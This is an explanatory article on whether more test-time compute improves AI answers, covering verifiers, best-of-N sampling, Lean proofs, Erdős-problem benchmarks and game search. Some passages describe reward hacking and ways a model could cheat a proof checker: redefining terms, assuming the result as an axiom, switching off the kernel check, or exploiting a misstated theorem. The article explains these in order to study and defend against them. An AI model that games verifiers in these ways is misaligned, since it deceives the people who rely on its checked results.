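# Does more test-time compute always improve results? Search in closed games and in open-ended tasks

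## What would it mean for more test-time compute always to help?

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation that a trained AI system uses while working on one task. It is separate from training compute, which a developer uses beforehand to build the system. A chess program that searches for a move for ten minutes instead of ten seconds uses sixty times as much test-time compute, with no new training. A chatbot that writes sixty draft answers instead of one also uses roughly sixty times as much.

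The extra computation takes three main forms. A system can sample many answers to the same question from a language model in parallel and return one of them. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A game program can search a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. More compute lets it look further ahead before it applies an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is when the game has not yet ended. A language model can also reason for longer in a single run, writing out pages of working (its "chain of thought") before it answers. Developers combine these forms, for instance by drawing 64 samples that each contain a long chain of thought.

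Some of these methods are skills that the model learned in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) includes long chains of thought and the use of many cooperating copies of a model among these skills, and distinguishes them from methods applied from outside the model, such as taking a vote over finished answers.

In chess and Go, more search has been associated with stronger play for decades, and many people expect the same in mathematics, programming, science and advice. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they expect to improve and on who or what checks the answers.

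### Generators and verifiers

Suppose a user asks a language model for a short program that finds the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list or, when the list has an even length, the average of the two middle values. The model is the generator, and each program it writes is a candidate. The verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or scores the candidates. Here the user has three unit tests, which are small inputs with known outputs. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, the list 5 should give 5, and the list 4, 9, 7 should give 7.

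One candidate sorts the list and returns the item in the middle position. It passes all three tests because all three lists have an odd length, but for 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, where the median is 2.5. It is a false positive, an incorrect candidate that the verifier accepts. Another candidate computes the median correctly for every list but prints "2.0" where the first test expects "2". Because the test compares text, the verifier rejects this correct candidate, which makes it a false negative.

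A perfect verifier, which papers also call an "oracle" or "optimal" verifier, accepts every correct candidate and rejects every incorrect one. The three unit tests are only a proxy, a verifier whose result is correlated with what the user wants but is not the same thing. Other proxies include a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer, and a second language model that scores each candidate out of ten.

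In rejection sampling, a system draws candidates until one passes its verifier, then returns that candidate. In best-of-N, it draws a fixed number N of candidates, scores them all with the verifier, and returns the one with the highest score. A system can also do without a separate verifier and return the most common answer among its samples, which works for questions with short answers, such as a number, but hardly at all for essays.

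### The promise

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay on seventy years of AI research. It argues that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, and that two of them, search and learning, "seem to scale arbitrarily". The methods that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go some twenty years later. Sutton's other two cases, speech recognition and computer vision, show the success of learning from data, so the essay's evidence for search comes only from board games. The essay is also about research strategy over decades, and its argument could be right even if each further second of thought did not improve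 each answer.

Five years later, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) extended the claim to language models. The post announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success) to use its chain of thought. OpenAI wrote that o1's performance "consistently improves" with more training and with more time thinking. A chart plots its accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. On the 2024 contest, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. With one sample per problem, o1 solved 74%. It solved 83% when it took the most common answer among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples.

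McLaughlin's 2024 essay *AI Search* argues directly from games to language models. McLaughlin had worked on Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and in 2019 replaced Stockfish, whose chess knowledge was written by people, as the top chess program. Leela's team then trained larger networks but still lost the top spot because, McLaughlin argues, "Stockfish had better search". If so, adding search to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, might improve them as it did Stockfish. McLaughlin even asks whether search could let them start automating AI research now, without the giant computing clusters of 2030.

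A companion note, *Search vs Training*, makes the more modest claim that search brings "quicker intelligence in narrow domains", even if training bigger models is more efficient in general. In it, McLaughlin describes always letting the engine search as long as it could when preparing for chess tournaments, for the satisfaction of knowing that the answer was correct, although its play was already beyond any human's after three seconds. This habit makes sense only if the engine's later answer is at least as good as its earlier one, which is a reasonable assumption for chess engines but is disputed for chatbots.

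A claim that more compute always helps must also specify a range of compute. Tillman distinguishes models that improve with extra compute only up to the most they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it, which he calls "compute extrapolation". For example, a model trained on chains of thought of at most 100,000 tokens (word fragments) would extrapolate if it did still better with a million. Tillman thinks that o1 and its early rivals would not have done so, and that laboratories began to get past this limit only within about the last year, perhaps only in some fields. A smooth upward curve may therefore flatten at a point that nobody outside the laboratory can predict, since outsiders do not know how much compute the developer used per task in training. Extra compute would then stop helping, which is disappointing, but less so than if it made results worse.

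### Four things that might improve

A claim of steady improvement may refer to any of four quantities, which can move in different directions. Suppose we return to the median program, this time using best-of-N with a second language model that scores each candidate out of ten. Using invented figures, suppose also that a correct program saves the user 20 minutes and a wrong one makes the user spend 60 minutes looking for the bug.

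| Candidates drawn | Newest candidate | Its mark | Any correct one so far? | Highest mark so far | Is the returned program correct? | Minutes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong: computes the mean | 3 | No | 3 | No | −60 |
| 2 | Correct, plain | 6 | Yes | 6 | Yes | +20 |
| 3 | Wrong: forgets to sort | 5 | Yes | 6 | Yes | +20 |
| 4 | Wrong for even lengths, beautifully commented | 8 | Yes | 8 | No | −60 |
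| 5 | Correct | 7 | Yes | 8 | No | −60 |

Coverage, also written pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N samples is correct. By definition, it cannot fall as N grows, because a correct sample stays in the set when more are added. The highest proxy score cannot fall either, because adding samples to a set never lowers its maximum. Both quantities are monotone, meaning here that they never decrease as compute grows. A chart that shows either one rising with N is therefore no evidence that users get better answers.

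By contrast, selected accuracy, the probability that the returned answer is correct, can fall with more draws. In the table, the system returns a correct program after two or three draws but a wrong one after four, because the fourth candidate is wrong but scores highest. The fifth draw adds another correct program, but the system still returns the fourth. When selection is so strong that the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls, researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. The step from three draws to four is a small example.

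OpenAI's announcement includes a real example of a system that could generate correct answers but not reliably select them. The company entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming into the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many more programs and submitted the 50 that did best on public tests, tests the model had written and a learned score. It earned 213 points. Fifty submissions picked at random would have earned 156 on average, so selecting by these proxies added nearly 60 points. But when OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection step, the score was 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could already write gold-medal programs, but only the contest's own grading, not the proxies, could reliably identify them.

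More test-time compute may produce more correct answers and still leave the user worse off, if the added errors do more harm than the added correct answers do good. Suppose a system writes programs and returns nothing when no candidate passes its tests. Each correct program saves the user 20 minutes, and each wrong one wastes 60. With one try per request, the system returns 30 correct programs and 10 wrong ones on 100 requests, so the user breaks even. With ten tries per request, it returns 50 correct programs and 40 wrong ones, and the user loses 1,400 minutes overall. The extra tries cut the number of unanswered requests from 60 to 10, but they added 30 wrong programs and only 20 correct ones.

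### One question or the average

A method can improve results on average while predictably making them worse on particular questions. Suppose half the questions in an exam are easy and half are hard. Each sample is correct with probability 0.7 on the easy questions and 0.4 on the hard ones, where all the wrong samples give the same answer. With one sample per question, the model scores 55% overall. With a majority vote among five samples, accuracy rises to about 84% on the easy questions and falls to about 32% on the hard ones, which brings the overall score to about 58%.

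More votes can also lower the average score. In this exam, the average peaks at about eleven votes and then declines. With a very large number of votes, the model gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, so it scores 50%, which is less than it scored without voting.

OpenAI's tables show weak signs of the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1's overall accuracy rose from 77.3% with one sample to 78.0% with a vote among 64 samples. Accuracy rose in physics and chemistry but fell in biology, from 69.2% to 68.4%. A drop of less than one point may well be noise, and the earlier model o1-preview gained almost eight points in biology from the same procedure. Still, "consistently improves" described average accuracy, which can rise even when the answer to a particular question gets worse.

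### Anytime algorithms

In 1988 Dean and Boddy described "anytime algorithms", programs that improve their answers as they run. A user can stop such a program at any time and take the best answer it has found so far. A route planner, for example, might find a route of 52 kilometres almost at once, one of 47 after a second, and then one of 60, which it discards. Its answer never gets worse because it keeps the shortest route found so far, and it can compare routes by adding up their kilometres.

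The guarantee depends entirely on that last condition. A best-of-N system also keeps its best candidate so far, so it is an anytime algorithm with respect to the verifier's score. It is one with respect to actual quality only if the verifier ranks the candidates correctly. The verifier overrates the table's fourth candidate, much as a sign reading 40 kilometres would make a 60-kilometre road seem shorter than it is.

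Some methods do not keep earlier answers. A model that reasons for longer in one run may reach the right answer early, abandon it later and return only its final answer. Russell and Zilberstein drew a related distinction in 1991 between interruptible algorithms, which have an answer ready at any moment, and contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance and produce a single answer for that budget. A contract algorithm's answer for a two-minute budget need not build on its answer for one minute.

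Older researchers also did not assume that a program should run for as long as possible. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) considers problems where finding the optimal answer is infeasible or not worth the computation. It surveys ways to manage time and uncertainty when a system consists of several anytime algorithms. One component's rough answer is then another's input, and the system's designer has to decide where extra time would most improve the result.

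### Closed games, open-ended tasks and the ground between

A closed game, such as chess or Go, has fixed, fully known rules that decide the result exactly. A program can check positions for checkmate billions of times without a false positive, but in the middle of a game it usually has to rely on its evaluation function, which can be wrong. An open-ended task, such as giving medical advice or writing software that other people will have to maintain for years, has no complete, mechanical test of success.

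Many tasks lie between closed games and open-ended tasks. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Programming contests judge solutions with hidden tests, which work almost like the rules of a game. Tasks also vary within a field. In programming, the median function has a short, exact specification, and a thorough tester could be a nearly perfect verifier for it, but a request to "make this code base easier to work with" has neither an exact specification nor a verifier of that quality.

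The o1 announcement offers some early evidence that this difference matters. Human trainers compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to challenging, open-ended prompts. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. Because the comparison is between two models, not two amounts of compute for the same model, it cannot show by itself that longer thinking failed to help on those tasks. But the gains came in subjects where answers are comparatively easy to check.

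## Why does a perfect verifier make every extra attempt worthwhile?

Suppose a language model solves a certain hard problem in 2% of its attempts, and a perfect verifier checks each one. Call the success rate of a single attempt p, so here p = 0.02. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, or 0.98. If the attempts are independent, like throws of a die, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one is correct is therefore

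coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Coverage is 2% after one attempt, about 64% after 50 attempts (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.36), and about 98% after 200.

With a perfect verifier, selected accuracy follows the same formula, because the system returns a correct answer whenever at least one sample is correct. If every sample is wrong, the verifier rejects them all and the system returns nothing.

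Attempt N + 1 makes a difference only if the first N all failed, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the chance of success, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This amount is always positive but shrinks with each attempt. When p is 2%, the second attempt adds 1.96 percentage points, the 51st about 0.7 and the 201st less than 0.04.

Whether another attempt is worth its price is a separate question, but it is easy to answer if p is known. A system that stops at its first success makes another attempt only when all the earlier ones have failed, and the new attempt has the same 2% chance of success as the first. If a correct answer is worth more than 50 times the price of one attempt, the system should keep trying until it finds one.

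### How long the search takes

The search takes 1/p attempts on average. Let T be this average. The system always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and has to start over, which takes another T attempts on average. So T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p, or 50 attempts in the example. Half of all searches succeed within 35 attempts, but more than a third need over 50.

For small p, coverage is close to 1 − e^(−pN), so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as N grows. In the example, it halves with every 34 or 35 further attempts. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) contrasts this with selection by an imperfect score, where accuracy can approach 100% much more slowly or fall.

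False negatives slow the search but don't make it return wrong answers. Suppose the verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones at random. An attempt now has a 0.01 probability of being both correct and accepted, so the average search takes 100 attempts instead of 50. The chance of success within 200 attempts is about 87% instead of 98%.

The exception is a verifier that rejects every correct answer the model can produce. For instance, if a test expects "2" but all the model's correct programs for computing a median print "2.0", no number of attempts will get one accepted. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, acknowledge this possibility but say it is unclear whether it occurs in practice. They also count a check that does not finish within its computing budget as a false negative.

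### Why published curves look different

Researchers usually report averages over many problems, which do not follow the formula for a single problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. With one sample per problem, the programming model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. With 250 samples it solved 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-sample system.

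Coverage in these experiments often rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, so each tenfold increase in samples added about the same number of percentage points. The gains are uneven for a single problem with p = 0.02, where going from 1 sample to 10 adds 16 points, going from 10 to 100 adds 68, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds the last 13.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the difference to the mix of problems. On each problem the chance of failure falls exponentially, but many problems have very low success rates, and these dominate the average once the model has solved the easier ones. An invented test with four problems shows the effect:

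| Samples | Coverage at p = 0.3 | Coverage at p = 0.03 | Coverage at p = 0.003 | Coverage at p = 0.0003 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 8% |
| 10 | 97% | 26% | 3% | 0.3% | 32% |
| 100 | 100% | 95% | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 26% | 80% |

Each tenfold increase adds about 24 points to the average, because each time a different problem is going through its steepest rise.

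Other mixes of problems give a power law, in which every tenfold increase in samples divides the failure rate by the same factor. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average of (1 − p)^N is exactly 1/(N + 1), so ten times as many samples leave about a tenth of the failures. The more problems crowd near p = 0, the more slowly failures fall. (The power law that Brown and colleagues fitted is for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly the same as the failure rate once failures are rare.)

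A smooth average curve is therefore weak evidence about any one question. A user who does not know p must also treat each failure as evidence that p is low. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first attempt on a random question succeeds half the time, but after 50 failures the next attempt has a 1 in 52 chance of success.

For *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran an older OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, twice on 48 extremely hard mathematics problems, with slightly different set-ups. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total. If it had had the same one-in-eight chance on every problem, it would have solved about eleven across the two runs. Instead, it solved four problems both times and 40 not at all.

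### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good gave a more general argument for extra information in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. It concerns an ideal Bayesian chooser, an agent that assigns a probability to every possibility, updates these correctly on new evidence and always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Good proved that free information can never lower the expected utility of such an agent's choice. In symbols, if U(a) is the utility of option a and X is the information,

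max over a of E[U(a)] ≤ E[max over a of E[U(a) | X]]

On the left, the agent picks one option before seeing X, while on the right it picks the best option for each possible value of X. The right side cannot be smaller, because the agent can still pick the same option whatever X is.

For example, suppose exactly one of two answers is correct, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Without further information, the best choice is A, which is right 60% of the time. If a free test picks the correct answer 80% of the time, an ideal chooser follows it and is right 80% of the time. If the test is right only 55% of the time, A is still more likely to be correct even when the test picks B, so the ideal chooser ignores the test and stays at 60%. A program that always follows the test drops to 55%.

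Neither test is a perfect verifier, but the theorem only requires the chooser to know how reliable the test is. A best-of-N system picks the answer with the highest score without accounting for how often wrong answers score that high. This does no harm with a perfect verifier, because an ideal chooser would also trust the verdict completely.

Good's chooser is also an ideal Bayesian, which already knows everything that follows from what it knows. It would know the best move in any chess position at once, and search would tell it nothing new. Real programs have to search because they lack this ability. Good's theorem is about observing the world, so it does not guarantee that further computation will improve a limited program's choice. Search also takes time and electricity, so its results are not free information.

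Even for the ideal chooser, the guarantee holds only in expectation. With the 80% test, there is a 12% chance that the test leads the chooser to drop a correct A for B. But there is a 32% chance that it leads the chooser to switch from a wrong answer to the right one, so following the test is still the better policy.

### Five assumptions

The promise that more attempts always help, and eventually succeed, depends on five assumptions:

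1. The success rate p is above zero. If the model cannot produce a correct answer, or none exists, further attempts only use up compute.
2. The verifier has no false positives. If it sometimes accepts wrong answers, they can put a ceiling on accuracy that no amount of sampling will lift.
3. The attempts are not all wrong in the same way. If every attempt starts from the same misreading of the question, 50 attempts may be worth little more than one.
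4. Verification is cheap. With p = 0.02, someone or something has to check 50 candidates, on average, for each success.
5. The system is free to keep the best answer it has found, and to return nothing if it has found none.

The third assumption matters a great deal when only an average success rate is known. A model that scores 2% on a hundred problems might have a 2% chance of solving each one, in which case 200 attempts per problem would solve about 98 of them. Or it might always solve the same two problems and repeat the same mistake on each of the others, in which case 200 attempts per problem would still solve only two.

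The fourth condition often takes the most work to satisfy. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge for AI systems to produce proofs in specialised areas of research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. For the second round, the organisers needed thirty referees for 39 submissions, with two or three on each. At that rate, 50 attempts at one problem would need 100 to 150 referee reports.

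*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) covers answers whose quality is a matter of degree. It defines the value of a budget of N samples as the expected highest score among them. The scores come from a reward model, so they are only a proxy for quality. The expected highest score cannot fall as N grows, but under the paper's assumptions each additional sample raises it by less than the last.

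### Proofs that a computer can check

Outside games, formal mathematics comes closest to meeting all five assumptions. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Mistakes in the parts of Lean that help find proofs pose little danger, because the kernel rechecks the proofs they produce.

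AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, was an early success of this approach. Working with a separate geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. After people translated the problems into Lean, AlphaProof searched for up to three days, far longer than the contestants had. During the search it also generated variants of the problems and trained on its proofs of them, so some of its test-time compute was also training compute. It solved three of the six problems and failed on the two in combinatorics. Because Lean checked its candidate proofs, searching longer could produce a correct proof or no proof, but not a wrong proof accepted as correct.

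### A fixed budget and a larger one

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), which Epoch AI released in September 2026, measures what extra attempts achieve on open research problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five AI models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, to prove it or its negation in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

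Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Over all attempts, including the first run, the results were:

| Problem | Outcome | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
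| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 attempts | – |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. The question is, in effect, whether such a set can be packed much more tightly than the powers of two. Astra showed that it can. One of its two disproofs came in the first run but cost $405. The test software had let Astra overspend by charging it at another model's lower prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the official score.

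The first run cost roughly $20,000 and gave two official solutions, while all attempts together cost over $220,000 and gave five. More compute produced more proofs, but the success rates vary as widely as in the invented test above. A second attempt at problem 74 or 126 added nothing to the count, while problems 548 and 571 each took three attempts to yield one success.

These results don't show whether p is small or zero for the 56 unsolved problems. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 172 failures in a row would still happen about 18% of the time. At that rate, a problem would need 100 attempts on average, or about $30,000 even at the original limit of $300 each. A conjecture could also be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof and p is exactly zero.

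To rule out false positives, Epoch AI accepted a proof only if it passed Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and compares the submission's statement of the conjecture with a trusted copy. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again. These steps stop a model from cheating by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, assuming the result as an extra axiom, or switching off the kernel's check while compiling. The verdict still depends on the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox working correctly. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI says that Lean surely has bugs but that it expects false positives to be exceedingly rare.

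False negatives are the larger problem. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result missing from Lean's standard library. With a $300 limit, a correct proof of that kind might never reach the checker, however many times the model tried.

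### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has verified its own releases less evenly. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, presented ten new results from an internal version of Astra, and the model formalised all ten arguments in Lean. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result.

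Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure at the end of November. OpenAI said the results were at different stages of verification and that some of those without a Lean proof might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others relied. OpenAI revised fourteen more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable but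 some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification.

The verifier is nearly perfect for the formalised results, so three more hours of thinking can only add to what mathematicians know. More thinking about the other results produces both correct and incorrect manuscripts, which specialists have to tell apart. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification.

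The release does not show the model's success rate either. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but OpenAI published only the manuscripts it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed, but it has not done so.

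Some of the manuscripts solve problems on Bloom's list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. The increase from five does not show what more test-time compute would have done for Astra, because a different model produced the results in OpenAI's release under different conditions.

### The statement as written

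A proof that Lean accepts may still prove the wrong statement. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose someone who doesn't know this has ordinary subtraction in mind and states in Lean that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. An AI system could disprove the statement with a = 3 and b = 5, because Lean computes (3 − 5) + 5 as 5. Lean's kernel would be right to accept the disproof, but it would be a false positive for the person who asked, because the claim they meant is true.

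A long search makes such slips more dangerous, since a loophole is often much easier to find than a proof of the real theorem.

Ambiguity in the original question can cause the same trouble. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on 353 formalised statements of Erdős problems. It resolved nine statements from seven problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Problem 741 is about the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never settles as one counts higher, so mathematicians also define an upper density, based on the highest level the share keeps returning to, and a lower density, based on the lowest. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the lower-density version is still open.

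Still, checking a statement is far less work than checking proofs, because a person has to do it only once per problem, however many attempts the model makes. Epoch AI took the statements for 50 of its 68 conjectures from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. It had AI write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. When the benchmark came out, Epoch AI warned that these 18 might still contain errors and was looking for more Lean experts to read them.

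## How much has more search improved play in chess and Go?

In chess and Go, a program that gets more time to search usually beats the same program with less. Part of the reason is that the rules give every position an exact value, which a long enough search would find. But programs almost never search that far except near the end of a game, so they rely on estimates of that value.

### Working back from the end

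Suppose two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. With one or two matches left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, the player to move loses, because either choice leaves the opponent with one or two. With four or five, the player to move wins by leaving three, and with six the player to move loses again. The same reasoning shows who wins from a pile of any size.

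The same procedure works for every two-player game that must end, involves no luck and hides nothing from either player. Each position in such a game has an exact value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly. In chess, the value is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

The general procedure is called minimax. It gives a final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. If White is to move in an earlier position, that position gets the highest value among the positions that can follow it. If Black is to move, it gets the lowest, since Black wants the opposite result. The program calculates values back to the current position in this way, then picks a move that leads to the best value for the side to move.

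### Solved games and endgame tables

Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, after computations that began in 1989. They searched forward from the opening until they reached positions with ten or fewer pieces, then looked up the exact values in a table of all such positions, about 39 trillion.

Takizawa (2023) reached the same result for Othello in *Othello is Solved*. The solution is "weak", meaning it gives a way to secure at least a draw from the opening position. (A "strong" solution would cover every possible position, and an "ultra-weak" one would give only the opening's value, not a way to achieve it.) Takizawa's program never loses, but it may not take full advantage of an opponent's blunder.

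Takizawa first used Edax, an existing Othello program, to estimate the values of nearly three million positions in which 50 of the 64 squares were still empty. Takizawa then selected 2,587 whose estimated values, if correct, would prove that the whole game is a draw. To check them, Edax solved about 1.5 billion later positions exactly, visiting about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in the process. All 2,587 estimates were correct. A wrong estimate would have required more computing time but could not have led to a false proof. Edax spent much of the computation on positions where one side already seemed to be clearly winning, because even a large estimated lead is not a proof.

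Chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions, far too many for this approach, but people have built complete tables, called tablebases, for positions with up to seven pieces including the kings. Tablebases are built by retrograde analysis, which starts from every checkmate and works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When no more positions can be classified, the rest are draws. In one seven-piece ending, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, far more than any program could find by searching forward.

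### What programs do when they cannot reach the end

Programs search exactly near the end of the game and use estimates before that. *OLIVAW* (2021), a paper about an Othello program, reports that strong Othello programs search the last 20 to 30 moves completely. In the middle game, they examine hundreds of millions of positions for each move without reaching the end.

When a chess program cannot finish the minimax calculation, it stops at a certain depth, measured in plies (single moves by one player), and applies its evaluation function there. Minimax then works these estimated scores back to the current position, just as it would exact values. Plaat (1996), in *Research & Re-search*, says that searching deeper generally improves the decision, which is why researchers put so much effort into making the search efficient.

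Most of that efficiency comes from alpha-beta pruning. Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B, and the search has found that A leads to a score of +3 for White after Black's best reply. The program then turns to B and finds that the first reply it checks leads to +1. B is worth at most +1, since Black can choose that reply, so the program can skip Black's other replies to B. The final choice is as good as that of a full minimax search to the same depth.

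Alpha-beta saves the most work when the program looks at the best moves first. With 35 legal moves in every position, a full search eight plies deep reaches about 2.3 trillion final positions, while alpha-beta with this ordering needs only about three million. The program can therefore search almost twice as deep as a full search for the same amount of work.

Modern programs also skip moves that merely look bad. According to Stockfish's FAQ, version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per ply on average at a depth of 50, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. It can therefore miss a short forced checkmate that a plain minimax search would find at a lower depth. Stockfish searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, so it may come back to the skipped moves later.

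This repeated search makes Stockfish an anytime algorithm, with a move ready whenever its time runs out. When the depth-20 search returns a different move from the depth-19 search, the program cannot check which is better, so it is built on the assumption that the deeper search is more reliable.

### Monte Carlo tree search

For decades nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go. The breakthrough came with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree unevenly and spends most of its effort on promising moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the standard version, called UCT. It repeats four steps:

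1. Select: starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each level until the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand: add that position to the tree.
3. Evaluate: use the exact result if the game is over there. Otherwise, estimate the value, for instance by playing random moves to the end of the game or by asking a neural network.
4. Back up: add the result to the running average of every position on the path, counting it from the point of view of the player who is choosing.

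When time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average. During the search, "most promising" means the move with the highest value of

average result + c × √(ln n / m)

where n is the number of visits to the current position, m is the number of visits to the position after the move, and c controls how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected.

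Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times, trying move A 80 times with an average of 0.60 and move B 20 times with an average of 0.50. With c = 1, A scores about 0.84 and B about 0.98, so the search tries B next, although its average is lower. If B's average stays at 0.50, the search returns to A once B has had about 40 visits in total.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT converges to the best move as the number of visits goes to infinity. The growing bonus makes the search keep returning to every move, so the tree eventually reaches the final positions, where exact results replace estimates. Inferior moves also get a shrinking share of the visits, so the averages approach the minimax values.

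But the theorem guarantees nothing for any particular finite budget. A search that eventually finds the best move may still recommend a good move after 1,000 visits and a bad one after 10,000. Nguyen and Ramanujan also cite a 2007 result by Coquelin and Munos that, in the worst case, the time needed grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. The evidence that more search helps within realistic budgets therefore has to come from games.

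### Elo ratings and the Belle matches

Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points, a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%, or odds of ten to one, as the statistics magazine Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. Only differences matter, and ratings from separate groups of players are hard to compare. The system also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C, which fails completely in games like rock-paper-scissors.

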